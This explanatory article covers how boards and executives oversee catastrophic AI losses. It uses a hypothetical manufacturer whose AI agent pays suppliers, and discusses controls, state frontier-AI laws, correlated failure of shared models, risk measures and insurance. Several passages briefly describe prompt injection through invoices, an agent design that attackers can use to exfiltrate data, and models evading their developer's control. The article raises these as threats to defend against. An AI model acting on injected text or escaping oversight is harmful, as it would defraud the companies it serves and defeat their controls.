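# How boards and executives oversee the risk of catastrophic loss from AI

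## What boards and executives do about risk when a company uses AI

Overseeing AI risk is part of corporate governance, the system by which shareholders, directors and managers direct a company and check on one another. It covers how much harm from AI systems a company is prepared to risk, who keeps the harm within that limit, and how directors learn whether it is exceeded. Most uses of AI could do only small harm, such as giving a customer a wrong answer or wasting an hour of work. A few could cause a catastrophic loss, which is one large enough to threaten the company's survival or do mass harm to people outside it. Companies had procedures for rare, very large losses long before AI, and current guidance for boards mostly extends those procedures to AI.

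### What the board does and what it leaves to others

The board of directors is a company's highest governing body. Shareholders elect most or all of the directors, many of whom have other jobs and meet only a few times a year. In some countries, companies have a single board of executives and outside directors. In others, such as Germany, a supervisory board of non-executives appoints and oversees a separate management board.

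The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, wrote its principles of corporate governance to fit both structures. Under these principles, the board selects the chief executive, monitors their performance and replaces them when necessary. It reviews strategy and annual budgets and oversees the largest spending decisions, acquisitions and sales. It also sets the company's risk appetite, which is the amount and kind of risk the board is willing to accept.

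In March 2026 COSO (2026), a joint body of five associations of accountants, auditors and finance executives, published twelve guiding principles for boards along similar lines. Protiviti's *COSO’s guiding principles for board oversight* (2026) summarises one of them as making the board responsible for seeing that technology and data practices fit the company's strategy and risk appetite. Another has the board oversee management's approach to risk and internal control. COSO describes the principles as illustrative, and boards are not required to follow them.

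Directors do not run controls themselves, such as approving invoices, handing out passwords or testing software. In McKinsey's panel discussion *The board’s role in managing emerging AI risks*, Guy Gecht, who chairs the board of the electronics company Logitech, said that the board's role "is not to manage AI". Directors leave this work to others partly because they lack the time, and partly because a director who had designed a payment check would be a poor judge of whether it works.

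Gecht added that the board should ensure the company moves fast enough to gain from AI, with clear guardrails where failure is unacceptable. So the people who oversee AI risk are often also pressing for more AI, and a board that discusses risk and adoption separately will probably get the balance wrong.

A board's oversight of AI depends on the information it receives. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) calls for the board to be able to see how the company uses generative AI, which produces text, images or code and can also carry out tasks. COSO suggests that a committee of legal, compliance, technology and risk staff receive regular reports on adoption, incidents and changes to high-impact uses, and pass on what the board needs. Those overseeing AI should also be able to ask for independent validation of what management tells them.

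### The executives, committees and auditors

The chief financial officer (CFO) manages the company's budgets, accounts and cash, and often its insurance. According to EY's *Four questions boards are asking CFOs about AI governance*, boards now expect the CFO to express AI risks in financial terms and to redesign controls where AI has changed the work.

Banks and insurers usually have a chief risk officer, who leads the staff who measure risk across the company and challenge managers' estimates. Many other companies give the job to the CFO or the head of legal affairs.

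The chief information security officer protects computer systems and data from attack and misuse, including the logins that AI software uses. Deneen DeFiore, who holds this post at United Airlines, argued on the McKinsey panel that the job now requires looking beyond cybersecurity, because AI also affects operations, revenue and, in air travel, safety.

The audit committee is a small group of directors, ideally independent of management, who oversee the accounts and the systems of control. Internal audit is the company's own team that checks whether controls work. The OECD considers it good practice for internal auditors to report to the audit committee, so that they do not depend on the managers whose work they examine. Not every company has such a team, and the Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's international body, acknowledges in its *Statements of Position* that internal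 audit is not a requirement for all organisations.

The external auditor is an outside accounting firm that gives an opinion on the company's financial statements. That opinion does not cover whether the company's AI is safe.

Companies often arrange these roles using the Three Lines Model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) revised in July 2026. *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) describes operating managers as owning the risk and running the controls, specialist risk staff as advising and challenging them, and internal audit as giving independent assurance without taking management decisions. Real jobs fit these roles less neatly. For example, a CFO whose department pays the bills owns the risk of wrong payments, but the board also asks the CFO to estimate that risk, which is a good reason to have somebody else check the estimate.

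### A company whose AI agent pays its suppliers

A hypothetical manufacturer has annual revenue of $600 million and keeps $40 million in the bank. It receives about 2,000 supplier invoices a month, averaging $15,000 each, so it pays suppliers about $30 million a month, or $360 million a year. It has handed this work to an AI agent, an AI system that takes actions as well as giving answers. The agent reads each invoice, compares it with the purchase order and releases the payment.

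Companies can buy AI products that make payments. The German business software company SAP offers an *Accounts Payable Assistant* to trigger payments and perform risk checks. The payments company Melio has launched a network whose agents log into suppliers' billing systems and make payments there. *Top Agentic AI Use Cases For AP Automation In 2026*, from the analyst firm Forrester, recommends a slower start, with AI first handling invoice capture, exceptions and contact with suppliers, then moving to more risk-sensitive functions once those uses have been shown to work. Payments would presumably come in the later stage.

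The IIA's *Glossary Comparison* (2024) defines **risk** as the positive or negative effect of uncertainty on objectives. The institute's 2017 definition, which was closer to everyday use, was the possibility of an event that affects objectives, measured by its impact and likelihood. The manufacturer's objective is to pay the right supplier the right amount on time. The agent could pay an invoice twice or misread a decimal point. A criminal could send a forged invoice or use prompt injection, which means hiding text in a real invoice that the model then follows as an instruction.

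A **control** is any measure that makes a loss less likely or smaller. The manufacturer has four controls. The confidence threshold in the first row follows an example from COSO, in which an agent posts entries automatically only when its confidence is above a tested level, and staff review the rest.

| Control | What it prevents | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| The agent pays only if its confidence in the match is high; a clerk handles the rest | Most misread invoices | The model misreads an invoice with high confidence |
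| The employee who configures the agent cannot approve its payments or change the threshold alone | Fraud by one employee | Two employees collude, or an approver stops looking |
| The bank pays only accounts on a list that the agent cannot edit | Payment to a stranger's account | The agent overpays a real supplier, or a fraudster gets onto the list |
| The bank refuses to pay out more than $2 million a day | Loss of the whole balance in one day | Losses continue below the cap until someone notices |

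The last two are hard limits, meaning they are enforced outside the AI model. They hold however badly the model behaves, as long as the agent has no other way to get to the money. The confidence threshold is weaker because it relies on the model's own output, and COSO warns that generative AI can be confidently wrong.

**Residual risk** is the risk that remains after the company has applied its controls. Without the cap, a fault could send out the whole $40 million before anyone reacted. The cap limits losses through this channel to $2 million a day, or $6 million if nobody checks from Friday to Sunday. It does little against slow errors. An agent that overpaid every invoice by one percent would cost the company $3.6 million in a year without coming near the limit. The cap also doesn't prevent losses that don't pass through the bank account. The agent could leak suppliers' bank details, or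 fail to pay a critical supplier, who then stops deliveries and halts production.

**Risk appetite.** The board decides whether that residual risk is acceptable. Describing acceptable risk as "low" gives management little guidance. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) prefer to set a maximum probability per year of a given amount of damage. The manufacturer's board might accept up to $1 million a year in ordinary payment errors, and at most a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of losing more than $10 million.

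Campos and colleagues then turn such a limit into pairs of measurements, one indicating the level of risk and the other the strength of the controls. If the risk measurement passes a set value, the control measurement must reach a set value too. For the manufacturer, the rule could be that once the agent handles more than half of all payments by value, staff must catch at least 95% of the forged invoices that the company plants as a test. The hard part is showing that 95% is enough to keep the risk within what the board accepted, which requires estimating how often real forgeries arrive and how much each would cost.

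Campos and colleagues, writing for companies that build AI models, describe a risk tolerance that society sets, ideally through regulators. A manufacturer's board has a much weaker claim to accept harm on behalf of strangers than to accept a loss on behalf of its own shareholders.

**Assurance** is a conclusion, backed by evidence and given by someone independent, that a claim holds. The head of accounts payable may report that all four controls work, but because they run those controls, someone independent has to check. Internal auditors might compare 200 past payments with the delivery records, submit forged invoices to a test copy of the system, and try to exceed the daily cap with the agent's own login. The IIA adds that assurance involves comparing the subject with established criteria, so the company has to decide beforehand what counts as working. The more the auditors examine, the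 more assurance they can give.

When a manager approves accounting entries after looking only at the AI system's output, COSO treats the approval as reliance on the AI rather than a check on it. If the entries matter for financial reporting, COSO expects the company to keep evidence such as the model version, the configuration and the reasons for the sample tested. If the manager repeats the AI's matching for all or some of the entries, COSO accepts that the company may need less evidence about the AI itself.

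### Developer and deployer

The manufacturer's agent runs on a model that another company built. The company that builds an AI model is the developer, and the company that uses it is the deployer. Often a third firm rents the model from the developer and sells a finished payment product to the deployer.

The developer chooses the training data and the model's built-in safeguards, and decides when to release a new version. The deployer decides what the agent may access, how much it may spend and who reviews its work. COSO notes that a deployer that buys generative AI from a vendor has a limited view of the training data, model updates and the vendor's own controls.

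This matters most when the model changes. In one of COSO's illustrative cases, a legal team uses AI to find clauses in contracts, and a vendor's update makes the software worse at reading documents. A quarterly review reveals the problem, and the team restores the old version within 24 hours. A quarterly review might be adequate for contracts that lawyers read anyway, but about $90 million would leave the manufacturer's bank account between reviews.

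A deployer's failures mostly hurt the deployer, its customers and its suppliers. One of the most capable models, however, may be in use at thousands of companies at once, or help someone to do mass harm, so its developer's board has to consider losses that would never appear in the developer's own accounts.

### Why an agent raises other questions than a chatbot

A chatbot's mistakes can be expensive. EY mentions a professional services organisation that suffered financial and reputational harm after it included inaccurate AI-generated information in a report. Someone had the chance to read that text before sending it, but when an agent pays an invoice, the money may be gone before anyone checks the payment.

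Ordinary payment software also acts without a person, and companies have trusted it for decades. It follows rules that a programmer wrote, so a tester can check the rules and expect the same result next time. COSO contrasts older rule-based bots with generative AI, whose outputs are probabilistic and may shift when the data, the instructions or the model changes. An AI agent can act without a person, as payment software does, but it is as unpredictable as a chatbot, so a successful test last month is weaker evidence about it than about a rule-based program.

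How much control an agent needs depends on what it can do. Rich Isenberg, a McKinsey partner, said on the firm's panel that an employee may let an agent use email or a calendar, but an agent that approves invoices needs more controls. He added that many technology teams consider a system healthy if it is running. Checking only that an agent is running would not reveal that it is paying the wrong people.

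Large companies are adopting AI agents quickly. *The state of AI in 2026*, a McKinsey survey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), found that 40 percent of respondents at organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue reported scaling agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22 percent. These figures do not measure how much money or access the companies have given their agents.

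AI use in general is wider but, so far, fairly shallow. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69 percent of firms actively use AI. Nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity at their own firm over the previous three years. Many boards therefore still have time to set limits before agents take over work the company depends on.

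### Four questions for the board

EY suggests that CFOs ask where the company uses AI, what would happen if that work went wrong, and how well the company identifies and prevents failures. A board also needs to know where the cost would fall and which people are accountable. For the manufacturer, that makes four questions:

1. How large could the loss be? The daily cap gives a figure for one kind of failure. The board also needs figures for a slow error, a data leak and a halt in production.
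2. Who bears it? The manufacturer may be able to recover part of the money from the bank, an insurer, the software vendor or the supplier who received too much. Whatever it cannot recover falls on its own capital, and some of the harm may fall on outsiders.
3. Who answers for it? The CFO's department runs the payments, the security chief protects the agent's login, and the vendor can change the model. Somebody must have the authority to switch the agent off, and the directors have duties of their own.
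4. What evidence would show that the risk is under control? A month without a wrong payment is some evidence about common errors. It says very little about a failure that might happen once in twenty years.

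## What counts as a catastrophic loss

People use "catastrophic" to mean three things about AI: a company loses more than it can absorb, many companies lose money at the same time because they rely on the same model, or AI does mass harm to the public, whether or not any company fails as a result. One event can be all three, but often it is only one, and a limit that a board designs for one kind may not cover the others.

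The word "existential" causes the same confusion. In September 2026, Intelligent Insurer's *AI poses existential risk for enterprise organisations* reported the view of the insurer AXA XL, which was referring to a threat to the survival of a business. In the same month, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* reported that a researcher at the AI developer Anthropic put the odds of human extinction from AI at more than 10%. A director who asks about "existential AI risk" could get an answer about business failure or about human extinction.

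### A loss that one company cannot absorb

How large a loss a company can absorb depends on its cash, its profits, what it can borrow at short notice and what it could sell. The manufacturer whose AI agent pays its suppliers has $40 million in the bank and pays suppliers about $30 million a month. If the agent sent $5 million to a fraudster, the company would have a bad year. A loss of $30 million would leave enough cash for about ten days of supplier payments, before counting wages. The company could fail even if its factories were worth several times the loss, because a company can run out of cash while it still owns more than it owes.

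No standard dollar figure defines a company-ending loss, so each board needs its own. The useful figure is the smallest loss that would leave the company unable to pay its debts on time. If the manufacturer needs at least $15 million in the bank to get through a normal month, and cannot borrow, the figure is $25 million.

Whether a loss is catastrophic also depends on how fast it happens. A one-percent overpayment on every invoice, at $3.6 million a year, would take about seven years to add up to $25 million, and somebody would probably notice in that time. If the company lost the same amount in two weeks, it might have no chance to raise money.

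### Many companies losing money at once

Accumulation means many losses from one cause at the same time. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines, banks and hospitals on the same day. A widely used AI model could fail in a similar way. Its developer might release an update that makes it misread invoices, or an attacker might find a prompt that makes the model ignore its instructions at every company that uses it.

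Each company might survive its own loss, but a firm that promised to compensate many of them might not survive the combined claims. Suppose a hundred customers each lose $5 million and claim it from a software vendor with $50 million in assets. Together they can recover at most a tenth of the $500 million they are owed. An insurer that covered all hundred would have the same problem, so insurers try to limit how much they can lose from any one cause.

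Accumulation also takes away a company's fallback. The manufacturer can hire temporary clerks or switch vendors if only its own agent fails, but if the same model fails everywhere, thousands of companies will be looking for the same clerks.

A board can find out how many of its own departments use the model behind its software, though it cannot easily find out how many other companies do. Payment, customer service and stock control products from three vendors may all run on one model, and a company that lists its AI by product name would count them as three separate risks.

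### How state law defines mass harm

The clearest definition of mass harm comes from California's SB 53, also known as the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which the state enacted on September 29, 2025. It covers developers that train "frontier" models, meaning general-purpose models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. The database AGORA holds the text as *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025). The law defines a catastrophic risk, which is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with such a model will materially contribute to either of these:

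- the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people
- more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property.

The harm must also come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
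- evades the control of its developer or user.

The law excludes harm from information that people could find in much the same form elsewhere and harm from lawful activity of the federal government. It also excludes harm involving a model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute. Damage to intangible property counts toward the billion dollars, but a fall in a company's share price does not.

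New York's RAISE Act now uses the same thresholds. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the original version set the thresholds at 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damages. The amended text, published by the New York State Senate, lowered the first figure to more than 50 people and adopted California's three kinds of model behaviour and its exclusion of lost share value. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the governor signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

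Illinois has since adopted a definition that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls virtually identical. It also takes effect on January 1, 2027. By October 2026, AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) listed all three states as having enacted such laws.

No state based the figure of 50 people on a calculation of what society can bear. An earlier draft of California's SB 53 used more than 100, according to a State Assembly committee analysis. California's Department of Technology must review some of the law's definitions every year, such as that of a frontier model, but not its definition of catastrophic risk.

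SB 53 was still in force in November 2026, when *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, advised California on implementing it. Congress could override the law, which does not apply where federal law preempts it. *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) described one such proposal in the House in June. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported on a Senate draft that would also override state AI laws.

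The state definitions suit developers of powerful models but are a poor guide for most other boards. A billion dollars is 25 times what the manufacturer has in the bank, so a loss far below that threshold would bankrupt the company.

The definitions also poorly fit losses that add up across many companies. If a faulty update made payment agents at a thousand companies overpay suppliers by $2 million per company, the total would be $2 billion, twice the threshold. The event would probably not count, however large it became, because a mistaken overpayment is not theft and the model would not have attacked anyone or escaped anyone's control. Even if the agents had done something like stealing, a court might have to decide whether a thousand losses from one update were a single incident.

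### Why a company's loss can be smaller than the harm it does

Most large businesses have limited liability, so shareholders can ordinarily lose no more than they invested. People injured by a company can claim against its assets and insurance. Once those run out, the victims bear the rest of the harm.

Limited liability changes which precautions are worth paying for. Suppose an AI developer has $500 million in assets and no insurance, and each year there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its model causes $10 billion of harm for which it would be liable. The expected harm is $10 million a year, but the shareholders' expected loss is only $500,000 because they cannot lose more than the $500 million.

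A safeguard that removed the risk for $2 million a year would prevent five times as much harm as it cost. But it would cost shareholders four times as much as it saved them, so a board that counted only their money would reject it. Economists call such a company judgment-proof because it cannot pay what a court might order it to pay.

Harm can also meet California's threshold without threatening the company that caused it. A company that earns $100 billion a year could do $1 billion of damage and earn the money back in four days. By contrast, a $30 million fraud could ruin the manufacturer without causing mass harm.

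Penalties under the new state laws do little to close the gap. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. It applies only to "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, although smaller developers would be less able to pay for harm they caused. New York and Illinois allow up to $3 million for repeat violations. The penalties are for breaking rules on matters such as safety frameworks and incident reports, and victims still have to sue under other laws.

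Despite limited liability, courts sometimes hold a company's owners responsible, and directors can be liable for what they do personally. Executives also care about their reputations and about other people. But a limit on the company's own losses may not protect the public, so the board needs a separate limit for harm to outsiders.

### The losses companies report now

Most losses that companies have reported so far are much smaller. EY's *AI risk is already hitting the P&L. What do CFOs do next?* cites the firm's Responsible AI Pulse Survey, in which 98% of companies reported financial losses linked to AI risks, two-thirds had lost more than $1 million, and the estimated average loss was $4.9 million.

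The article gives no date, sample size or method for these figures. They may come from a 2026 round of the survey or from one region within a round, since EY publishes both. The 2025 round is better documented. EY (2025) surveyed 975 senior executives in 21 countries in August and September of that year. All had some responsibility for AI, and their organisations had annual revenue of more than $1 billion (Insurance Journal, 2025). Of the respondents, 99% reported losses and 64% had lost more than $1 million. EY "conservatively estimated" the average loss at $4.4 million, and put it at $3.9 million for the 100 British respondents.

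An average loss of $4.9 million is less than half a percent of revenue at a company of that size. Even for the smaller manufacturer, it would be about an eighth of its money in the bank.

EY also counts a broad range of losses, including money spent on pilot projects that never grew, rework after using poor training data, new security weaknesses, the cost of fixing regulatory breaches, and legal exposure from biased decisions. Failed pilots were an ordinary business cost before AI, and counting them as AI losses helps explain why nearly everyone reports one.

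An average also doesn't show how the losses are spread. A hundred companies would have an average loss of $4.9 million if each lost that amount, or if 99 lost $1 million each and one lost $391 million. The losses could threaten a company's survival only in the second case.

EY sells services for managing technology risk, so it benefits if executives believe that unmanaged AI is expensive. *AI governance has entered its next phase* (Jackson and McLain, 2026) directs readers of another EY survey to those services, and McLain leads EY's work on AI in technology risk in the Americas. Outsiders also cannot check the answers behind these figures against company accounts. The figures are still reasonable evidence that small AI losses are common at large companies, but they are almost no help in estimating how often very large ones occur.

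Insurance executives expect the danger to grow. In March 2026 two American bodies of actuaries, the specialists who estimate risks for insurers, published their annual survey of emerging risks. In it, 8% of senior leaders chose adverse AI outcomes as the risk with the greatest impact on their organisation in 2026 (Musselwhite, *AI-related risks rank highest for long-term emerging risks among C-Suite*, 2026), and 27% chose them for three or more years ahead (Risk & Insurance, *AI and Geopolitical Shifts Top Emerging Risks for Insurance Industry in 2026*, 2026).

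Risk & Insurance counts just over 100 senior leaders among the survey's more than 350 respondents, whereas Musselwhite describes all 350 as senior leaders. If the smaller number is right, about 27 senior leaders chose AI for the longer term and about eight chose it for 2026. The difference is still clear, but it is a difference in opinion, because respondents chose the risk they thought would matter most and did not have to say how likely it was or what it would cost.

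Nearly 10% of the senior leaders chose cyber events and adverse AI outcomes as the pair of risks with the greatest combined long-term impact, and just as many paired AI with unusual financial volatility. Among leaders of consulting firms, 35% already ranked AI as the top risk for 2026. They may see problems earlier because they work with many companies, though some also sell advice about them.

### A hundred AI agents, with and without a shared model

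The chance of a large loss depends heavily on whether failures happen together. For example, a corporate group might have a hundred business units, each of which uses an AI agent and has a 1% chance each year of a failure that costs $5 million.

The expected annual loss is the sum of all possible losses, each multiplied by its probability in a year. For the group, this is 100 × 1% × $5 million, or $5 million a year.

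Suppose first that the failures are independent, so that a failure in one unit makes a failure in another no more likely. The probability of exactly *k* failures in a year is then

C(100, *k*) × 0.01^*k* × 0.99^(100 − *k*),

where C(100, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* units out of a hundred. The chance of no failures at all is 37%. One or two failures are common. Adding up the probabilities for ten or more gives about one in 13 million, so the group can practically ignore the possibility of losing $50 million or more in a year.

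Now suppose that all hundred agents run on one model and fail only when that model fails, which has a 1% chance of happening each year. The group loses $500 million if the model fails and nothing otherwise, so its expected annual loss is again $5 million. But if the group can absorb a loss of up to $200 million, it now has a 1% chance of ruin every year, or nearly 10% over a decade.

Most companies fall between these two cases. If only a tenth of each unit's risk came from the shared model, the chance of losing all $500 million would be one in a thousand each year. That is still about 13,000 times the chance of ten independent failures, so a small shared weakness can add more to the risk of losing everything than all the separate weaknesses combined.

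Past experience can also mislead the board, because the shared model is the more dangerous arrangement but would have the better record. The group would probably go for decades without a failure. If failures were independent, it would have at least one in 63% of years, and staff would get used to investigating them.

### What each measure of risk hides

Banks and insurers describe large losses with two further measures. **Value at risk** is the smallest amount that the loss will stay at or below with at least a given probability. The group with a shared model has a 99% chance of losing nothing, so its value at risk at 95% is zero.

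**Expected shortfall** is the average loss in the worst outcomes. At 95%, it covers the worst 5% of them. For the shared model, those consist of the 1% in which the group loses $500 million and another 4% in which it loses nothing:

(1% × $500 million + 4% × $0) ÷ 5% = $100 million.

| Measure, per year | Independent failures | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $5 million | $5 million |
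| Value at risk at 95% | $15 million | $0 |
| Expected shortfall at 95% | $17 million | $100 million |
| Value at risk at 99.5% | $20 million | $500 million |
| Chance of losing $50 million or more | About 1 in 13 million | 1 in 100 |

Expected loss is the same in both cases, so it is useful for budgeting but not for judging whether the group would survive.

Value at risk at 95% is misleading here because it ranks the two cases the wrong way round. It is $15 million for the independent failures and zero for the arrangement in which a shared failure could ruin the group. At 99.5%, it includes the $500 million loss, but it would still miss a shared failure with a one-in-a-thousand chance. Whatever percentage the company chooses, value at risk doesn't reflect the size of the losses beyond that point.

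Expected shortfall does include those losses, and the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, adopted it in place of value at risk for trading losses. But it can be the same for a risk that could ruin the group and one that couldn't. The group's expected shortfall is $100 million, although it would lose either everything or nothing. A 5% chance of losing exactly $100 million has the same expected shortfall, and a group that can absorb $200 million would always survive that loss.

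The manufacturer's risk appetite has the same gap. Its board accepted at most a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of losing more than $10 million, which in finance terms is a $10 million limit on value at risk at 99.9%. The company would meet this limit whether the rare loss was $11 million, which it could survive, or $40 million, which it could not. The board should also set a maximum loss, whatever its probability, and enforce it with hard limits such as payment caps.

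### When nobody knows the probabilities

All these calculations assumed a 1% chance of failure, a number invented for the example. The main objection to such measures is that real companies would also be inventing their numbers. Catastrophic AI losses have been too rare to give a reliable rate, and the researcher who put the odds of extinction above 10% had no past cases on which to base that estimate. Models also change so often that last year's record may describe a different product.

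The results depend heavily on the guess about how likely the shared model is to fail. If the chance is 0.2% a year, the expected shortfall at 95% is $20 million. If it is 5%, the expected shortfall is $500 million. Value at risk at 95% is zero in both cases, but jumps to $500 million once the estimate exceeds 5%. A manager who wants a project approved could easily choose an estimate that produces the desired result, and reporting it to several decimal places would make the guess look like a finding.

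Other risks have become easier to measure. Climate change ranked first in the actuaries' survey in 2022 and has since left the top five. Risk & Insurance attributes the drop partly to better measurement and modelling, which have turned climate change from an emerging risk into one that companies manage routinely. AI risk may also become easier to measure, but boards have to make decisions about it before then.

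Boards and executives can assess catastrophic losses without precise probabilities. In a scenario exercise, the company takes one possible event and traces its consequences through the business to work out how much it would cost and who would notice. In a reverse stress test, the company assumes that it has been ruined and asks what could have caused it. British regulators introduced reverse stress tests for banks and insurers after the 2008 financial crisis.

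For the manufacturer, the test starts from a loss of $25 million. The bank will not pay out more than $2 million a day, so a fraud through that account would have to continue for 13 days to reach that amount. The directors can ask what could hide it for that long. Unpaid suppliers would complain, but perhaps not within two weeks. An employee who compares the bank statement with the delivery records would find the fraud on the first morning. But if the company has given that job to a second AI agent running on the same model, the same attack might work on both agents.

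This suggests two inexpensive changes. The company could have a person or an unrelated program check the bank statement each day, and it could ask the bank for a weekly cap of $6 million as well as the daily one. The company can decide on both without knowing whether the chance of such a fraud is 1% or 0.01%.

The directors should also look for AI failures that could ruin the manufacturer without involving its bank account. If wages and other fixed costs come to $800,000 a day, a halt in production would use up $25 million in about a month. The directors would then ask which AI failures could stop the factory for that long, and whether anyone could process the orders by hand in the meantime.

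Expensive safeguards are harder to decide on, because the company can't afford to guard against everything it can imagine. The board needs a rough probability, but it can start by working out how likely a loss must be to justify the safeguard. If a safeguard costs $1 million a year and would prevent a $500 million loss, it pays for itself when the chance of that loss is above one in 500 per year. Directors who could never defend an estimate of 1% may still be able to agree on whether the chance is above one in 500. If the loss would destroy the company, they might reasonably buy the safeguard at lower odds.

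A reverse stress test identifies only the causes that its participants think of, and it doesn't show which are the most likely. If it starts from the company's ruin, it also misses any harm to outsiders that the company would survive. A developer of frontier models therefore needs a second test, in which participants assume that more than 50 people have been killed or seriously injured and work out how the developer's model could have contributed.

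## What insurance and contracts cover and what stays with the company

A company that can't absorb a loss can try to pass it on by buying insurance or signing contracts that make a supplier pay. Both can work for modest AI losses, although many insurers are now rewriting their policies to exclude AI. The company usually still bears most of any loss large enough to put it out of business.

### What makes a risk insurable

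An insurer collects premiums from many customers and pays the few who have losses, which works only for some kinds of risk. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies six criteria for insurability, condensed from a list that Baruch Berliner published in 1982, to several AI risks. These include hallucination, in which a model confidently produces something false, and the failure of a model that many companies share.

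| Criterion | Hallucination at one company | Failure of a shared model |
|---|---|---|
| The loss happens by chance | Met | Met |
| The insurer can estimate its probability and size | Met | Partly met |
| Customers' losses are independent of one another | Met | Not met |
| The largest possible loss has a bound | Met | Not met |
| Some premium suits both sides | Met | Not met |
| Customers neither cause the loss on purpose nor grow careless once insured | Met | Met |

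An affordable premium would not cover this risk because the losses are not independent. Suppose the hundred AI agents that each had a 1% yearly chance of a $5 million failure belong to a hundred different customers of one insurer. The expected loss is $50,000 a year per customer, whether or not the failures are independent. If they are independent, the insurer needs about $20 million in reserve to cover its losses in 199 years out of 200. If all the agents fail together, it needs $500 million. Investors who want an 8% return on that reserve would add $16,000 to each yearly premium if failures are independent and $400,000 if they happen together. Few customers would pay the resulting $450,000 a year to insure against a 1% chance of losing $5 million.

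A fraud that ruins a single company meets these criteria better. The manufacturer whose agent pays its suppliers can lose at most $40 million from its bank account, because that is all the account holds, and a fraud there need not coincide with frauds at other companies. The insurer's difficulty is that it can't see whether anyone actually checks the bank statement each morning.

Mass harm from AI is hard to insure because nobody has a reliable estimate of its probability and the damage has no obvious bound. The risk also depends on the developer's own decisions about testing and release, and an insured developer might take less care.

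*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the insurer's lack of information as the most basic problem. It cites the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's research body, which found that generative AI fails three of Berliner's criteria for insurability outright, including those on the size of the largest loss and the gap between what the customer and the insurer know.

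### Which AI risks insurers say they cover

Leung and colleagues also compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance items. Fourteen were products or policy additions that expressly cover AI, six were ordinary kinds of policy, and six were actual or expected exclusions. Three people separately coded each of the 1,430 combinations, using mostly public material from insurers, regulators and the trade press. They found no position in 969 of them. Of the other 461, 53% were claims of cover, 28% were unclear and 20% were exclusions. The study's central finding is that insurers are sorting AI risks by type rather than accepting or refusing them all. For example, some concentrate on hallucination and others on intellectual property claims.

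Leung and colleagues grouped the threats into four tiers:

1. **Expressly insured.** Several products name the threat, as with hallucination, copyright infringement and the gradual loss of accuracy called model drift.
2. **Silent.** Policies neither clearly cover nor exclude the threat. One example is employees using AI tools without permission.
3. **Excluded.** Some insurers refuse the threat, though others may accept it.
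4. **Outside conventional insurance.** This tier holds three unlike cases: agents with an unsafe design, companies that lie about their AI, and dependence on a few models.

An agent is unsafe if it can see private data, read material from strangers and communicate with the outside world, because an attacker can use the material it reads to make it send out the data. The manufacturer's agent arguably has all three abilities, since it holds suppliers' details, reads their invoices and sends instructions to the bank. Leung and colleagues recommend removing one of the three before looking for insurance. Insurers have also long refused to pay for deliberate wrongs, which include lying about AI.

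The remaining insurance problem is dependence on a few models, the only one of the three that Leung and colleagues consider new. None of the products covers the combined losses when a shared model fails at many insured companies.

The study records what insurers say in public. If a product page mentioned hallucination, the coders counted it as covered, even though the contract might remove much of that cover. Leung and colleagues therefore treat their count of covered threats as an upper bound. They had no claims data to show what insurers pay, and two of the main specialist sellers had been writing this cover for less than two years.

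A companion paper compared the same threats with 3,054 publicly reported AI incidents. Seven products covered model drift, which appeared in none of the incidents, while only three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat. Drift may well cause losses that go unreported, but a buyer shouldn't assume that the most widely insured threat is the most likely one.

### The exclusions available since January 2026

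Most American businesses hold a commercial general liability policy, which pays when the business injures someone, damages property or commits certain other wrongs, such as defamation. Many insurers use standard wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk. In January 2026, ISO introduced three optional forms for excluding generative AI from this cover. *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from the agents' trade association Big “I”, describes the forms.

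| Form | Policy it changes | What it removes when the harm arises from generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations | Bodily injury and property damage |

The forms define generative AI as a machine-learning system that can create content or responses, which would include the language model behind the manufacturer's agent. They would affect the manufacturer's coverage if it used AI to write a machine's safety instructions and a customer's worker lost a hand by following them. General liability insurance never covered money stolen by a fraudster, so the forms would not change who bears that loss.

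The insurer W. R. Berkley has written a much broader exclusion for policies covering directors, professional errors and the management of benefit plans. It applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so CSIS warns that a claimant's lawyer might trigger it just by mentioning AI. Jones Day's *“A-Eye” on Coverage* quotes the exclusion's definition of AI, which includes any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions. Read literally, this could include a spam filter. Jones Day, a law firm writing for policyholders, points out that courts interpret exclusions narrowly and expect clear language.

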